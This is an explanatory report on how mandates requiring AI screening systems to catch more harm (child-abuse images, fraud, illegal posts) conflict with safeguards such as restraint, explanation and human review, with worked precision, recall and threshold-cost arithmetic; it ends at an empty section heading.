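# Conflicts between effectiveness mandates and safeguard mandates on the same AI system

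## What are the two kinds of mandate, and when do they conflict?

Governments impose two kinds of mandate on AI systems that screen content, payments and people. Effectiveness mandates require a system to catch more of a harm, such as fraud or child-abuse images. Safeguard mandates protect the people the system judges, for example by requiring it to leave lawful behaviour alone, give reasons for its decisions, or let a person check them. Both kinds often apply to the same system, and a change that helps a company comply with one can make it harder to comply with the other.

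One example is a British measure from November 2026. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), which sets out the UK online safety regulator's additions to its codes of practice, recommends that certain platforms use technology able to detect previously unidentified child sexual abuse images. Platforms already find known images by hash matching, in which software compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints from confirmed abuse images. A new image has no fingerprint on the list, so the platform needs a classifier, a model that estimates from the picture itself how likely it is to show abuse. The classifier can make mistakes, such as giving a high score to a parent's photograph of a child in the bath or a low score to a real abuse image.

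*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reported that the measure applies to large platforms, covers only content that users share publicly, and will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves it. The measure is a recommendation, but a platform that departs from it must show that it meets its legal duties by other means. The same package requires platforms to permanently ban any adult they find sharing such material, with exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report an image they did not want. An innocent user could therefore lose an account because of a wrong flag. The Online Safety Act, the 2023 law behind the codes, also requires platforms to have particular regard to users' freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. Platforms must therefore find pictures that are not on any list without removing lawful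 ones.

### Two kinds of rule, sometimes in one law

An *effectiveness mandate* is a rule that requires a system to find, stop or report more of some harm. A *safeguard mandate* is a rule that protects the people a system judges by requiring restraint, explanation, human review or appeal. A *flag* is the system's output marking an item, transaction or person as suspect. In *human review*, a person examines a flag, before or after anyone acts on it, and has the power to reject it. The same person can benefit from both mandates. A bank customer, for example, wants the bank to stop thieves and to let ordinary payments through.

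The Online Safety Act contains both. Its Schedule 4, *Codes of practice under section 41*, lets Ofcom recommend detection technology, but only as a means of complying with particular duties and subject to further constraints. Before ordering an individual company to use such technology, Ofcom must weigh the tool's accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias, the likely interference with lawful speech, the risk to privacy, and whether something less intrusive would do. Section 121 makes a safeguard a precondition, because Ofcom can order a company to look for child-abuse material, even in private messages, only with software accredited under the government's accuracy standards. Those standards came into force in September 2026, and by mid-November, according to Martin, Ofcom had not announced the accreditation of any tool.

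In other cases the two mandates come from different authorities. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) examines how the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, interacts with other EU laws. Two of the 56 national and regional authorities in its survey described repeated debates with youth-protection regulators over the design of age checks, in which one side stressed child safety and the other stressed data protection. A platform in this position answers to both regulators for the same age-check system. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents and concluded that a single AI decision can breach several regulations at once and expose a company to cumulative penalties. They based this on the wording of the documents rather than enforcement records, so it shows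 that companies are exposed to such penalties but not how often regulators impose them.

Similar pairs of mandates exist well outside social media:

| Area | Effectiveness mandate | Safeguard mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Online content | Detect and remove illegal posts (UK) | Give users reasons for a removal and a way to complain (EU) |
| Banking | Monitor transactions and report suspected money laundering (UK, EU) | Let customers contest significant decisions that a machine alone has made (EU) |
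| Public benefits | Reduce fraud and other improper payments (US) | Give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before payments stop (US) |
| Air travel | Screen passenger data for terrorism and serious crime (EU) | Have a person check each automated match (EU) |
| Chatbots | Respond to users who express suicidal thoughts (California) | Limit the processing of data about a person's health (EU) |

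### Measuring what each mandate asks for

Most detection systems give each case a score. The operator then chooses a *threshold*, the score above which the system flags a case. Suppose that a platform runs 1,000 images through a classifier and that 100 of them are harmful. With invented numbers, the results at two thresholds might look like this:

| | Meaning | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
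| Prevalence | Share of all cases that are truly harmful | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Recall | Share of truly harmful cases that the system flags | 80 of 100 (80%) | 95 of 100 (95%) |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags | 45 of 900 (5%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Precision | Share of flags that are correct | 80 of 125 (64%) | 95 of 275 (35%) |

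The recall and false positive rate at the chosen threshold are the system's *operating point*. In the right-hand column, the platform uses the same classifier with a different threshold, and it catches 15 more harmful images but wrongly flags 135 more harmless ones. An effectiveness mandate pushes an operator towards the right-hand column, while a safeguard mandate that requires restraint pushes it towards the left.

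People easily confuse the false positive rate with precision. At the high threshold, only 5% of harmless images are flagged, yet 45 of the 125 flags, more than a third, are wrong. Real harms are usually far rarer than one case in ten, which lowers precision further even if the classifier is just as good.

In *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025), an article for the Society for Computers and Law, the lawyer Graham Smith argued that even a modest number of false positives can disproportionately interfere with users' freedom of expression. A worthy aim does not rule this out, because the interference comes from the means. Smith added that a tool with access only to a post and some other platform data lacks context, and that for many offences guilt depends on facts outside the platform. Better image or text recognition alone will not remove the errors for those offences.

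### Four kinds of conflict

What stands in the way of complying with both mandates differs from case to case, and so does the remedy.

In a *contradiction*, no system can satisfy both rules. For example, one rule might require a bank to tell a customer exactly why it froze a payment, while another makes it an offence to reveal that the bank has reported the customer for suspected money laundering. Better software can't resolve this, so a legislature or court has to create an exception or decide which rule prevails. Legislatures often try to do this in advance. The DSA, for instance, applies "without prejudice" to a list of other laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Some authorities told the European Commission that such wording had not resolved conflicts in practice.

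In a *trade-off*, a platform can comply with both rules, but doing better on one means doing worse on the other. For example, a platform that lowers its threshold to catch more abuse images will also flag more family photographs. Ofcom treated detection as a trade-off in its draft code of June 2025, asking platforms to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" after considering the risk and prevalence of the harm on their service, the proportion of false positives, and how well they could identify those errors. For child abuse, platforms also had to consider the importance of keeping false reports away from the police.

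The draft put no number on any of this, so many different operating points would have complied, and Ofcom accepted that the effect on free expression could vary significantly between services. In the SCL article, Smith objects that users then cannot foresee how a platform will treat their posts, and that a court has little basis for judging whether the interference is proportionate. Smith also grants that Ofcom was in a difficult position, since it has to avoid prescribing technology too closely. A fixed limit on false positives would answer the complaint about predictability, but one number might suit neither a small forum nor a very large video service.

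Mandates can also compete for *shared capacity*, meaning the same staff or time. In May 2026 Ofcom referred to a new legal requirement to take down intimate images within 48 hours if the person shown did not consent to their publication. A moderator who has to establish whether a complaint is genuine must do so within the same 48 hours. The number of flags can also exceed *review capacity*, which is the number that the available staff can examine properly in a given time. If the 1,000 images in the table arrive in one day and the reviewers can examine 150 flags a day, they can deal with all 125 flags from the high threshold. The low threshold produces 275, so either 125 go unexamined or each gets little more than half the attention it needs. Hiring more reviewers would solve this problem but would not change the trade-off at the threshold.

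Finally, a conflict may be only *apparent*, because a better system meets both mandates. If the platform buys a classifier that catches 95 of the 100 harmful images and still wrongly flags only 45 harmless ones, it raises recall without wrongly flagging more images from lawful users. A company that knew only the old classifier would have thought that rules requiring 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate contradicted each other. So a company that says it cannot comply with both rules may be right about its present system even though another system on the market could comply. The better classifier also has a threshold, however, so the trade-off will return if a regulator asks for still more recall.

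One measure can involve several of these at once. Ofcom's recommendation on new abuse images creates a trade-off at the threshold and adds to moderators' work, and both problems should ease as classifiers improve. Ofcom also proposed in 2025 that platforms should detect fraud automatically, but it dropped the idea for now because, as Martin reported, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child-abuse images. It plans to consult on other harms in 2027. In effect, Ofcom avoided one conflict by withholding the effectiveness mandate until it trusts the technology more.

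### What the EU's study of overlapping duties found

The Digital Services Act required the European Commission to report by November 2025 on how the Act interacts with other EU laws. The Commission concluded that the laws mostly reinforce one another. It found a limited number of overlaps, for instance in the rules on complaint handling, deceptive design and the reasons platforms must give for their decisions. In most of these cases it saw no substantive conflict. Both provisions apply, and the company bears some extra cost.

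Industry respondents were less satisfied. Of the 21 platforms, marketplaces, trade associations and others in this group, 15 reported overlapping rules, 13 reported conflicting or contradictory ones, and two reported neither. This is a very small sample, and firms have an interest in having fewer duties. Only three respondents described themselves as very large online platforms, the group with the heaviest obligations under the DSA. Only six respondents gave examples, and most of these concerned duplicated contact points, disclosures about ranking, and details of traders. Perhaps the closest example to a conflict between effectiveness and safeguards was a trade association's objection that the European Media Freedom Act gives self-declared media outlets special treatment in content moderation, with 24-hour challenges that fall outside the DSA's system for managing risk. The figure of 13 out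 of 21 is therefore poor evidence of how often detection duties conflict with protections for users.

The Commission's more reassuring conclusion rests mainly on a comparison of legal texts, which can uncover contradictions but tends to miss trade-offs and competition for staff. For example, EU copyright law requires platforms to keep a work from reappearing after a rightsholder's notice, and also to provide a complaint procedure with human review. The Commission treats the DSA's more detailed complaint rules as a useful supplement, and the texts do not contradict each other. In practice, however, a filter that blocks more uploads will usually generate more complaints for the same reviewers. The survey provides little evidence of the size of such burdens. A few respondents estimated that 15 to 20% of their IT resources went to implementing new legislation, but most had no figures, and the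 estimate does not separate conflicting duties from new duties in general.

Sharper conflicts appeared in laws that EU countries had drafted but not yet adopted. Since 2022 the Commission has assessed about 160 national drafts against the DSA and has responded to 32 with formal opinions or comments. It often objected that a draft would breach the DSA's ban on general monitoring, which stops governments from requiring platforms to monitor everything users post. The Commission cited ten examples from six countries, including France, Germany and Italy. Some governments amended their drafts after talks, so the Commission's early review may partly explain why few contradictions survive in EU law.

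The UK is outside this system, and Smith observed that its Online Safety Act envisages the kind of monitoring duties that the DSA prohibits. A platform that operates in both places can still comply with both laws on this point. The DSA bars governments from imposing these duties, but the platform may choose to scan public posts in the EU, within the limits of privacy law.

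## Why does catching more mean flagging more innocent people?

Most of the public posts a platform scans are lawful. Even if its classifier rarely mistakes a lawful post for an illegal one, wrong flags can far outnumber correct ones because there are so many lawful posts. When the platform lowers its threshold for flagging to catch more illegal posts, most of the added flags are wrong too.

### Calculating precision

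Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *p* for prevalence. Out of *N* items, *pN* are harmful, and the system flags a share *r* of them, which gives *rpN* correct flags. The other (1 − *p*)*N* items are harmless, and the system flags a share *f* of them, which gives *f*(1 − *p*)*N* wrong flags. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives the precision, and *N* cancels out:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

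Suppose that a platform handles 10 million items a day and that 1 in 10,000 is illegal. It then has 1,000 illegal items to find among 9,999,000 lawful ones. Two thresholds might give these results:

| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Illegal items caught | 800 | 950 |
| Lawful items wrongly flagged | about 10,000 | about 100,000 |
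| Precision | 7.4% | 0.9% |

The loose setting catches 150 more illegal items than the strict setting and wrongly flags about 90,000 more lawful ones, or 600 for each extra catch. Its overall ratio is only about 105 wrong flags per catch because that includes the easy cases the strict setting already caught. A regulator deciding whether to ask for more recall should use the 600 figure.

When a harm is this rare, precision depends mostly on the false positive rate. Perfect recall at the strict setting's false positive rate would raise precision only from 7.4% to 9.1%. For half the flags to be correct at 80% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.008%, or one lawful item in 12,500. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* concludes that the false alarm rate also limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins on computer networks,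 and that the rate such software needs may be unattainable.

The formula also shows how much precision depends on where the operator uses the system. *SecureBank* (2025) describes a test of a card-fraud detector on 56,962 transactions, of which 99 were fraudulent. The detector caught 76 of the frauds and wrongly flagged 31 legitimate payments, so its precision was 71%. With the same recall and false positive rate on the platform's 10 million items, it would catch about 770 illegal ones and wrongly flag about 5,450 lawful ones, for a precision of 12%. Precision is lower on the platform because fraud was 17 times as common in the test as illegal items are there.

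Precision in a test is a poor guide to precision in use unless the prevalence is similar. In its proposals for accrediting detection tools, Ofcom acknowledged that terrorist and child-abuse material is rare on most services, but said its test sets might contain a higher share of it so that testers could check whether a tool recognises it. That is a sensible way to measure recall, but it would overstate the tool's precision on an ordinary service.

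The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on voluntary scanning for child abuse, confuses precision with the false positive rate. It states that a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, can be set to 99% precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". The second figure does not follow from the first, because precision also depends on how common abuse material is among the items scanned. A tool with a 0.1% false positive rate reaches 99% precision only if at least 9% of those items are abuse material. According to the same report, Microsoft identified abuse material in 0.00027% of the 9.6 billion items it processed in 2024. At that prevalence, a classifier with 80% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.2%. Microsoft's figure excludes any material it missed, but the true prevalence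 would have to be more than 30,000 times higher for the Commission's two figures to be consistent.

Companies can make the same errors sound alarming or reassuring by reporting them as a share of removals or of all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one in ten removals from Facebook and Instagram was a mistake, and that fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted was removed by mistake. Since Meta removed less than 1% of all content, the second figure would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

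### Moving along the curve or improving the system

The platform would like 95% recall with a 0.1% false positive rate, but its present classifier can't achieve both at once. Each threshold gives one operating point. Plotting all of these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical, gives a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve, which runs from the point where the system flags nothing to the point where it flags everything. The curve usually rises steeply at first, because the items with the highest scores are mostly those the classifier recognises well, and then flattens. In the example, recall reaches 80% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but raising that rate to 1% adds only 15 points of recall.

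Catching more harmful cases means flagging more harmless ones because some harmless cases look just like harmful ones. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) simulated purchases by AI agents that can spend money without asking a person, using prices and failure rates from real payment data. In the simulation, 14.6% of honest purchases cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, for innocent reasons, while dishonest sellers charged between 1.15 and 1.70 times the quote. When the researchers allowed the detectors to flag up to 10% of honest traffic, the price limit settled at 1.45 times the quote, and the system flagged only 3% of the overcharging cases. Doing better would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. The researchers built this overlap into the test deliberately, because without it a price limit would have separated the two groups perfectly, which they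 considered unrealistic.

A company that changes only its threshold moves along the curve. Narrowing what it scans has a similar effect. In January 2025, Meta cut back automated scanning for less serious violations. According to eMarketer's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier, and made fewer mistaken removals. A company can reduce mistaken removals this way without better technology, but it will probably miss more violations.

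Improving the system raises the curve itself, so the operator gets more recall at the same false positive rate. To see whether this has happened, a tester has to hold one error rate constant. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes such a test for an added component that looks for fraud rings, or groups of connected fraudulent transactions. The researchers compared each version with the original detector at the same number of false alarms. Within a single institution, the share of ring fraud that the system caught rose from 52.3% to 56.7%, while the false positive rate barely changed, from 0.167% to 0.170%.

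A newer model does not always catch more harmful content at the same false positive rate. *ExpGuard* (2026) compares three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, on financial, medical and legal content. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first generation caught 37.8% of harmful prompts, the second 22.7% and the third 35.5%. For harmful chatbot responses, the figures were 35.0%, 14.0% and 48.1%.

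### Where an operator sets its threshold

The best point on the curve depends on what each kind of error costs. Let *q* be the probability that an item is harmful, given everything the system knows about it. Let C_FP be the cost to the operator of a wrong flag (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a miss (a false negative), and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the item has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of *q* × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

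*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general rule that also counts the harm or benefit of correct decisions. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because the customer is annoyed. Given the example's other figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, but a $1,000 payment at less than 4%. The bank can therefore rationally refuse a payment that is almost certainly honest.

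An effectiveness mandate that penalises only misses raises C_FN but not C_FP. Suppose each miss costs a platform 1,000 in fines and each wrong flag costs it 10, mostly in handling complaints. Its break-even point is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, so it will flag an item that is 99% likely to be lawful. If the fine rises tenfold, the break-even point falls to 0.1%. If a safeguard mandate instead raises the cost of a wrong flag to 250, for example through compensation to users, and a miss still costs 1,000, the break-even point rises to 20%.

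The rule counts only the operator's costs. A user who loses an account with years of family photographs may suffer a loss far greater than 10, but that loss doesn't affect the platform's calculation unless the law or the prospect of losing customers makes the platform bear some of it. Elkan noted that if labelling a harmless case as harmful costs no more than labelling it correctly, the best policy is to label everything harmful.

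In the 10-million-item example, moving from the strict setting to the loose one pays only if a miss costs the platform more than 600 times as much as a wrong flag. If a wrong flag costs 10 and a miss costs 1,000, the ratio is only 100, so the platform would choose the strict setting. A fine above 6,000 per miss would make it choose the loose one. If a wrong flag costs 250 instead, even the strict setting loses money, since its 10,000 wrong flags cost 2.5 million and its 800 catches save only 800,000. The platform would then raise its threshold further and let through some of the illegal items it now catches, so a penalty for wrong flags can be too high as well as too low.

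Some operators have their own reasons to avoid wrong flags. *Topological Fraud Detection* argues that wrongly declining a customer's payment can cost more in lost future business than a single fraud does. Its system was therefore given a limit on false positives rather than a target for recall.

An operator needs a true probability to apply the rule, and a raw score often isn't one. Suppose engineers train a classifier on data in which half the items are illegal, and it gives a new item a 99% probability of being illegal. If only 1 in 10,000 items on the platform is illegal, the correct probability is about 1%, because illegal items were far more common in the training data. Elkan gave a formula for this correction. Models can also be overconfident when prevalence hasn't changed. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators and found all six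 overconfident. Rescaling each model's scores with a single number reduced the gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy by a factor of 2.8 to 6, without changing any of its decisions at the original threshold.

### When newer systems reduce both errors

The trade-off disappears only if every harmful item scores higher than every harmless one. Hash matching for known images comes close. The Commission cites an estimate that PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, produces no more than one false positive in 50 billion. At that rate, a platform that scans 10 million items a day would have about one false match every 14 years. Mistakes can still happen in other ways, such as when someone adds an innocent picture to the list of known images. Google's staff reviewed 1,834 items that its hash matching had flagged in 2024 and could not confirm ten of them as abuse.

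For material other than known images, an operator can often reduce both errors by switching to a better system. In Hu's results, every model judged the same 1,398 items, about half of them harmless. OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had the same false positive rate but missed only 19%. It also caught more than the older GPT-4.1 mini, but it wrongly flagged 9.7% of harmless items against the older model's 5.7%, so switching between those two would reduce one error and increase the other. High recall can mean little on its own, since Llama-3.1-8B caught 92% of the harmful items but also flagged 85% of the harmless ones.

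Pinterest has compared models on its own content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, checked AI labels and human labels against the judgments of policy experts. The figures below are for one policy area, in percentage points relative to a single review by a trained human moderator:

| Who labelled the content | Recall | False positive rate |
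|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with the original prompt | −8.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Majority vote of three AI labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |
| Majority vote of three human reviews | +3.3 | −1.9 |

GPT-5.4 had higher recall and a lower false positive rate than GPT-5, although part of the gain may come from a better prompt. Gemini caught more than the human moderator but also made more wrong flags, while Opus caught less and made fewer. The vote of three AI labels had the same false positive rate as GPT-5.4 and Opus but higher recall than either, because a majority can overrule a mistake that only one model makes. Three humans voting together beat the single human on both measures in this area, but no AI option did.

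Elsewhere AI has overtaken human reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that people beat every model tested at judging which videos advertisers should avoid, on a score that combines precision and recall. But by March 2026, Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reported that new systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with an error rate over 60% lower. Meta does not define that rate. If it is the false positive rate, wrong flags fell by more than half. If it is the share of flags that are wrong, catching twice as much with a 60% lower share would still mean at least a fifth fewer wrong flags.

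Extra investigation of uncertain cases can also reduce both errors. *FAA Framework* (2025) describes a system in which a language model gathers more evidence on card payments that a first detector rates as borderline. Recall rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on one set of transactions and from 68.7% to 79.0% on another. The system also cleared payments that the first detector had wrongly flagged, which lowered the false positive rate to 0.004%. At that rate, the platform with 10 million items would wrongly flag about 400 a day instead of 10,000.

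Google's advertising results reflect both better technology and action against fewer accounts. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025 credits its Gemini models with cutting wrongful suspensions of advertisers by 80%. eMarketer's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* adds that Google blocked 63% more ads than in 2024 but took action against 36% fewer accounts. Fewer suspensions alone could explain a fall of about 36% in wrongful ones. The larger fall suggests that Google also chose its targets better, and the share of its suspensions that were wrong seems to have fallen by about two-thirds. It is less certain that Google caught a larger share of bad ads, because advertisers may have submitted more of them.

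### What remains when harm is rare, ambiguous or adversarial

When harms are rare, even a large improvement can leave many innocent people flagged. If engineers cut the strict setting's false positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, the platform would still wrongly flag 1,000 lawful items a day while catching 800 illegal ones. Such a low rate is also hard to verify. Hu's benchmark has about 700 harmless items, on which a system with a 0.1% false positive rate would average fewer than one mistake. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.008%, a tester would need to run about 37,500 harmless items without a single wrong flag. Dobi and colleagues likewise size their validation samples mainly by the number of harmless items.

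An operator can raise precision by examining a narrower group of posts in which illegal ones are more common. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* compares this to medicine, where a positive test means more for a patient with a distinctive rash and a high fever than for someone picked at random. If the platform ran its classifier only on posts that users had reported, and 1 in 20 of those was illegal, the strict setting's error rates would give a precision of 98%. Reported posts are probably harder to judge than average, so the real figure would be lower. The platform would also miss every illegal post that nobody reported, and catching those is often the reason for requiring automatic detection.

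Accuracy is also limited when harms are ambiguous, because people disagree about the right answer. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models rated 60,668 comments from news sites. When the researchers had the models flag as many comments as human raters had marked toxic, the two models caught only 37% and 38% of those comments and flagged about 5% of the rest. Specialised classifiers caught between 45% and 73% on a larger set from the same source. A model that applies its own standard consistently will still show both misses and false positives if that standard differs from the raters'. At Pinterest, experts who reviewed the AI's false positives found that most were close to the policy line and few were plainly innocent. A better model can learn where a company draws that line, but a user still has a legitimate complaint if the company removes a post that falls just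 on the permitted side.

Adversaries try to make harmful cases look harmless. In Srivastava and Paul's simulation, the detectors flagged 53% of the cases in which an agent split a payment to stay under a limit, but none of the 27 in which it spread payments across different recipients. The detectors could see each payment, and each one was within the rules. Fraudsters also change their methods once a detector starts to work, so a threshold that suits this year's fraud may not suit next year's. *Topological Fraud Detection* handles changing traffic by recalculating the threshold from recent scores, which keeps false alarms within budget. If fraudsters learn to get lower scores, that method protects honest customers but lets more fraud through. With a fixed recall target, the bank would instead have to lower its threshold and stop more honest payments.

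## Does a duty to explain decisions weaken detection?

A duty to explain could weaken detection in two ways. A company might have to replace a complex model with a simpler one that is easier to understand but catches less. The explanation might also help offenders, by warning a suspect or by showing others how to avoid being flagged. A company can measure any loss of accuracy by running both models on the same data. The risk of helping offenders depends on who receives the explanation and how much detail it contains.

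### Do simpler models catch less?

An *interpretable* model is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a short list of if-then rules. A *black box* is a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret. Companies often keep using the black box and produce explanations from a second model that approximates its behaviour.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The argument mainly concerns structured data, meaning tables of facts such as age, income and past payments. On such data, Rudin writes, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once analysts have prepared the data properly. For example, US courts use COMPAS, a proprietary tool with more than 130 inputs, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. On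 data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could read its models, it found and corrected mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did.

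Rudin also objects that an approximate explanation can be wrong. If the second model matches the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are unreliable, and the reader can't tell which. The second model may also reach the same answers from different facts. A black box that uses age and criminal history but not race could produce scores that correlate with race. The second model might then use race to explain a prediction, which would mislead the defendant and the judge.

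Interpretability does have a price that designers can write down. One method that Rudin describes looks for the model that minimises:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Here λ is the accuracy the designer will give up to have one fewer rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. This can work for predicting arrests, which are common in the data. It would fail on the platform with one illegal item in 10,000, because a model that flags nothing there is wrong only 0.01% of the time. No rule could reduce errors by a full point, so the algorithm would return an empty list. The designer of an interpretable detector for a rare harm has to give misses much more weight than wrong flags, or set λ far lower.

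*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested Rudin's claim on two public-policy tasks: predicting which Portuguese students would fail and which houses near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. In both, the best black box beat the best interpretable model by less than one percentage point of overall accuracy. But tutors and tax assessors could handle only a quarter of the cases, so the researchers also measured precision among the quarter each model ranked highest. The best models of each kind tied at 77% for students, but for houses the black box reached 85% and the interpretable model 78%. At those rates, an agency that inspected 1,000 top-ranked houses would find 70 more that met the price threshold if it used the black box. Detection teams also have limited review capacity, so precision among the top-ranked cases matters more to them than overall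 accuracy.

The researchers then asked 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property to predict a model's output and name the factor that mattered most to it. On average, participants did about as well with black boxes as with interpretable models, and they found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many who saw a decision tree assumed that the factor at the top was the most important, even when it wasn't. However, the black box in this part of the study scored 78%, the same as the decision tree, so participants never tried to understand the much more accurate one that had scored 85% on houses. Someone contesting a decision also needs to find a mistake in the model, which is harder than predicting its output.

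Other evidence also suggests that the accuracy gap between interpretable and complex models is often small but sometimes matters. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which complex models were more accurate than interpretable ones, but only by a limited amount. In *Algorithmic Explainability*, Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that an interpretable model may be less accurate, for instance in medicine, but would rather face that loss openly than rely on approximate explanations.

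Rudin suggests two rules that a legislature could adopt. One would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The other, milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are. For a detection system, the report should compare recall at the false positive rate the operator uses, since models that differ by less than a percentage point in overall accuracy can differ much more in recall at that rate.

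### Images and text

Content moderation deals mostly with pictures and free text, where the case for opaque models is stronger. A pixel means nothing on its own, and the word "kill" can appear in a threat, a joke or a news report. A list of banned words is easy to explain, but it would flag all three and miss a threat that uses other words. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into these models without losing accuracy.

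Saliency maps, a common way to explain image classifiers, highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. In Rudin's example, the maps supporting the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same for one photograph of a dog. If a platform removed a parent's bath-time photograph of their child, the parent would learn little from a map that highlights the child, because the child would be central to both an innocent picture and an abusive one.

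Platforms can often justify a decision without explaining the model. When a platform removes a post in the EU, the DSA requires it to tell the user which facts and which rule it relied on and whether it used automated tools, but not how the classifier works. A user who learns that their post was removed as a threat can reply that it quoted a film. This duty takes staff time but leaves the platform free to use its most accurate classifier. It is less helpful to someone who suspects that the classifier treats one dialect more harshly than another, because showing this requires evidence about many decisions.

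### What banks want from an explanation

For *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2025), Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed 20 people who worked with AI in finance, including developers, managers and people in compliance roles. Each ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, then explained their ranking. Most treated accuracy and compliance as requirements a system had to meet before anyone would consider it. Ease of understanding determined whether staff would use the system, while cost and speed limited what was practical.

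The interviews suggest that a duty to explain affects some models more than others. Two participants at the same bank said European banking authorities did not allow black boxes in decision-making. But the paper's review of earlier research found that banks typically use complex models to detect fraud and money laundering, where they want to miss few cases while controlling false positives. One likely reason for the difference is that a fraud model often sends a case to an investigator, while a credit model may determine whether a customer gets a loan.

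Explanations also failed for reasons unrelated to accuracy. One developer showed business staff charts from SHAP, a tool that divides a model's score among its inputs, and found that the staff "would not understand it" because they were used to older statistical models, so the developer had to translate the charts into simpler categories. Other teams used language models to put such results into plain words, although one participant warned that the text might have little to do with the input. The sample was small and mostly European, and the researchers did not test whether these explanations improved decisions.

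### When an explanation makes people less accurate

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a mistake. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied people reporting illegal posts. Platforms rely on such reports to find material their classifiers miss. The 450 participants, all in Germany, each saw a simulated feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. They had to choose the German legal provision that each illegal post broke and give reasons. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short explanation, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. For everyone with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

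| | One suggestion with an explanation | Arguments for and against several options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct choice when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The small difference when the AI was right could be due to chance, but the difference of 28 percentage points when it was wrong could not plausibly be. If both figures held in practice, the AI would have to be right more than about 86% of the time for the single suggestion to give better results overall. The single suggestion was most harmful when the AI's answer was wrong but close to the right one.

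Trained raters scored people's written reasons on four measures, including how many of the legal elements they covered, and found no significant difference between the three groups. The paper's abstract suggests that a single explained suggestion can make the reasons worse than no help, but the detailed results don't support this. The choice of provision did suffer. Seeing arguments on both sides did not make people more restrained either. When the AI suggested too broad an offence, 92% of that group chose a severe measure such as removal, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The researchers excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of help leads to more wrong reports.

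### When an explanation would warn a suspect

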